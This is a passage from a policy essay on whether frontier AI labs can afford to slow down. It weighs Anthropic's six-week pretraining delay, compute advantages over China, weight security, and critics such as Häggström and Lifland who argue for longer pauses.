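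A cap on loss would not have covered the reinforcement learning run that OpenAI halted in August. Anthropic's six-week delay also does not cover reinforcement learning, since it affects only pretraining.

The exchange is more encouraging as an example of openness. Two close rivals told each other how their pretraining was going without revealing any weights. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing suggests that firms can benefit from this kind of disclosure. But each lab measured its own progress, and neither can easily check the other's figures without an evaluator. The labs may also find it easier to share a curve of past progress than to warn each other about a breakthrough still under way.

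### Whose lead paid for the delay

Anthropic had no secure lead when it slowed down. It was roughly tied with OpenAI, its closest rival, and neither company claims that it could keep a determined state from stealing its weights. The argument that labs need a secure lead before they can be cautious implies that Anthropic should have kept going. Armstrong and colleagues' formula for two teams that know each other's position sets the leader's safety level at zero when its lead is zero.

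One explanation is that the delay sets Anthropic back less than it seems. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another thought somebody would blow the whistle if the pause was a cover for racing. The embedded evaluators might notice as well. But even an honest pretraining delay can leave most of a lab's researchers and chips busy with other capabilities work.

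Anthropic's rivals had also slowed, though not on purpose. RogerDearnaley, who commented on the same post, estimated that OpenAI's safety problems that autumn had set it back by about the length of Anthropic's delay. If he is right, Anthropic could wait six weeks and expect to stay about level with OpenAI.

RogerDearnaley also guessed that American labs had made distillation harder, that Chinese labs were falling behind as a result, and that Anthropic was therefore less worried about China. If so, protecting models would have given Anthropic room to slow down, which would support the case for security. But public measurements so far show little sign that Chinese labs are falling behind. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones, a shorter gap than at the end of 2024.

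A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month gap if it delayed everything the lab does. Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than a few months ahead of each other and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-12-month lead. His estimate of the lead over China may be longer than three months because he knows about unreleased models, or because public tests overstate what open models can do.

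A short delay can also be worthwhile for a lab that would refuse to stop. RogerDearnaley supposes that Anthropic thinks AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. If each is equally likely to finish first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70%, and it falls to 60% if Anthropic quits.

Suppose a delay lowers Anthropic's chance of finishing first from 50% to 45%. If the delay achieves nothing else, the overall chance falls to 69%. But the delay is worth it if six weeks of safety work raises the chance that Anthropic's own AI turns out well by more than about two percentage points. On these invented numbers, Anthropic can delay its model and still refuse to stop alone without contradicting itself. This conclusion depends heavily on Anthropic's belief that it is safer than its competitors, which they presumably don't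 share.

This case shows that a lab can slow down a little while a rival is right behind it, at least when a recent accident has frightened the whole industry. We can't tell from it how Anthropic would use a long, secure lead. Anthropic might extend the delay, or it might feel less need for one.

### Slowing down to become secure

Aschenbrenner wanted labs to secure their models first so that they would have time for safety later. Parrack, writing for Forethought in October 2026, wants labs to slow down first and use the time to improve their security, because they are not on track to stop theft by a state. He uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below its top speed while continuing to sell AI to customers.

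He thinks the United States can slow down because its main advantage over China is computing power, where it leads by about nine to one. He considers a research lead of a few months less important. A slower pace might not delay progress much if it helps labs avoid accidents like those that set OpenAI back by weeks.

Parrack does not assume that nine times the chips means nine times the research speed. He estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The numbers are close to a square-root rule, and the other rows of this table follow from it:

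| Share of the American lab's computing power spent on research | Computing power compared with the Chinese lab | Research speed compared with the Chinese lab |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 29% | Equal | Equal |

Even if the Chinese lab uses all its computing power for research, as assumed in the table, the American lab could use more than 40% of its own for safety, security and customers and still pull ahead.

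Any computing power left over could run more copies of a model. If China put half of its computing power into research and one American project matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else. If three American labs each matched that amount, it would have 15 times as much. Parrack thinks the United States could then field several AI defenders against every Chinese AI attacker.

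The square-root rule also makes theft look more dangerous than it did in Levin's example. The thief in that example, who has a fifth of the leader's chips, would need about nine months for each step instead of 20. This strengthens Parrack's case for better security but weakens his claim that computing power makes a slowdown safe.

Slowing down before the weights are secure also gives a thief more use from a stolen model, because the model goes out of date more slowly if its owner has stopped building better ones. But a lab that waits doesn't expose a new and more dangerous model to the same thieves. Waiting therefore helps most if the lab improves its security quickly.

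### What if China catches up?

Parrack considers three ways the advantage in computing power could fail to protect the United States. One is that China might pool its computing power while American labs stay divided. The United States has nine times as much as China, so if four American labs split it equally, each would still have 2.25 times as much as all of China. But a lab that needed most of its chips for customers could fall behind, because it would have to use at least 44% of its computing power for research to match a Chinese project that used all of China's. An agreement between American labs would help, though Amodei warns that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

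Export controls might also fail, which would shrink the ninefold advantage during the slowdown. Pacing would not give China any chips, and American labs could switch theirs back to research. China would have to build data centres for any new chips it bought, and the construction could be seen in satellite images. Smuggled or rented chips are harder to count, so a government that relied on its advantage would have to keep measuring it.

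The third danger is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. A Chinese lab could have a better model than it had released, and the Americans might find out late. Suppose they discover that they are three months behind and return to full speed. If the two sides' models were equally good, the Americans would move at 1.9 times the Chinese pace, by Parrack's figure, and catch up in a little over three months. But if the better Chinese model nearly doubled the speed of research at the Chinese lab, they would never catch up. A leader that slows down therefore needs to keep some of its lead in reserve and have a good idea of what unreleased models its rivals have.

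These answers weaken the complaint that a slowdown helps China, but they apply only to a limited slowdown with chip controls in place. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and supports the chip bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass. Beijing had dismissed the September essay as a plan for American dominance.

### Critics who want a longer stop

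Other critics think Anthropic gave up far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that today's AI is six model generations away from AI that nobody can stop. If each 14-day wait stopped progress completely, the six waits would add 84 days. In the earlier illustration, where the lab keeps working with its old model, they would add only about 17 days.

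On Häggström's assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. But Amodei asks for a law that would impose the waits on everyone. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

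Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees about how much time safety needs. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The American lead over China is only months long, so even if the United States used all of it for safety, it would probably still need a deal with China. Better security could keep the lead from shrinking, but it wouldn't extend it to many years.

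Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to convince China that it is serious, and then negotiate hard. If China seems determined to race regardless, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race, while the government tried to slow China down. A pause as long as the open-weight gap would leave about three months for the negotiations. The failed 1946 talks on atomic weapons took six months to reach a vote.
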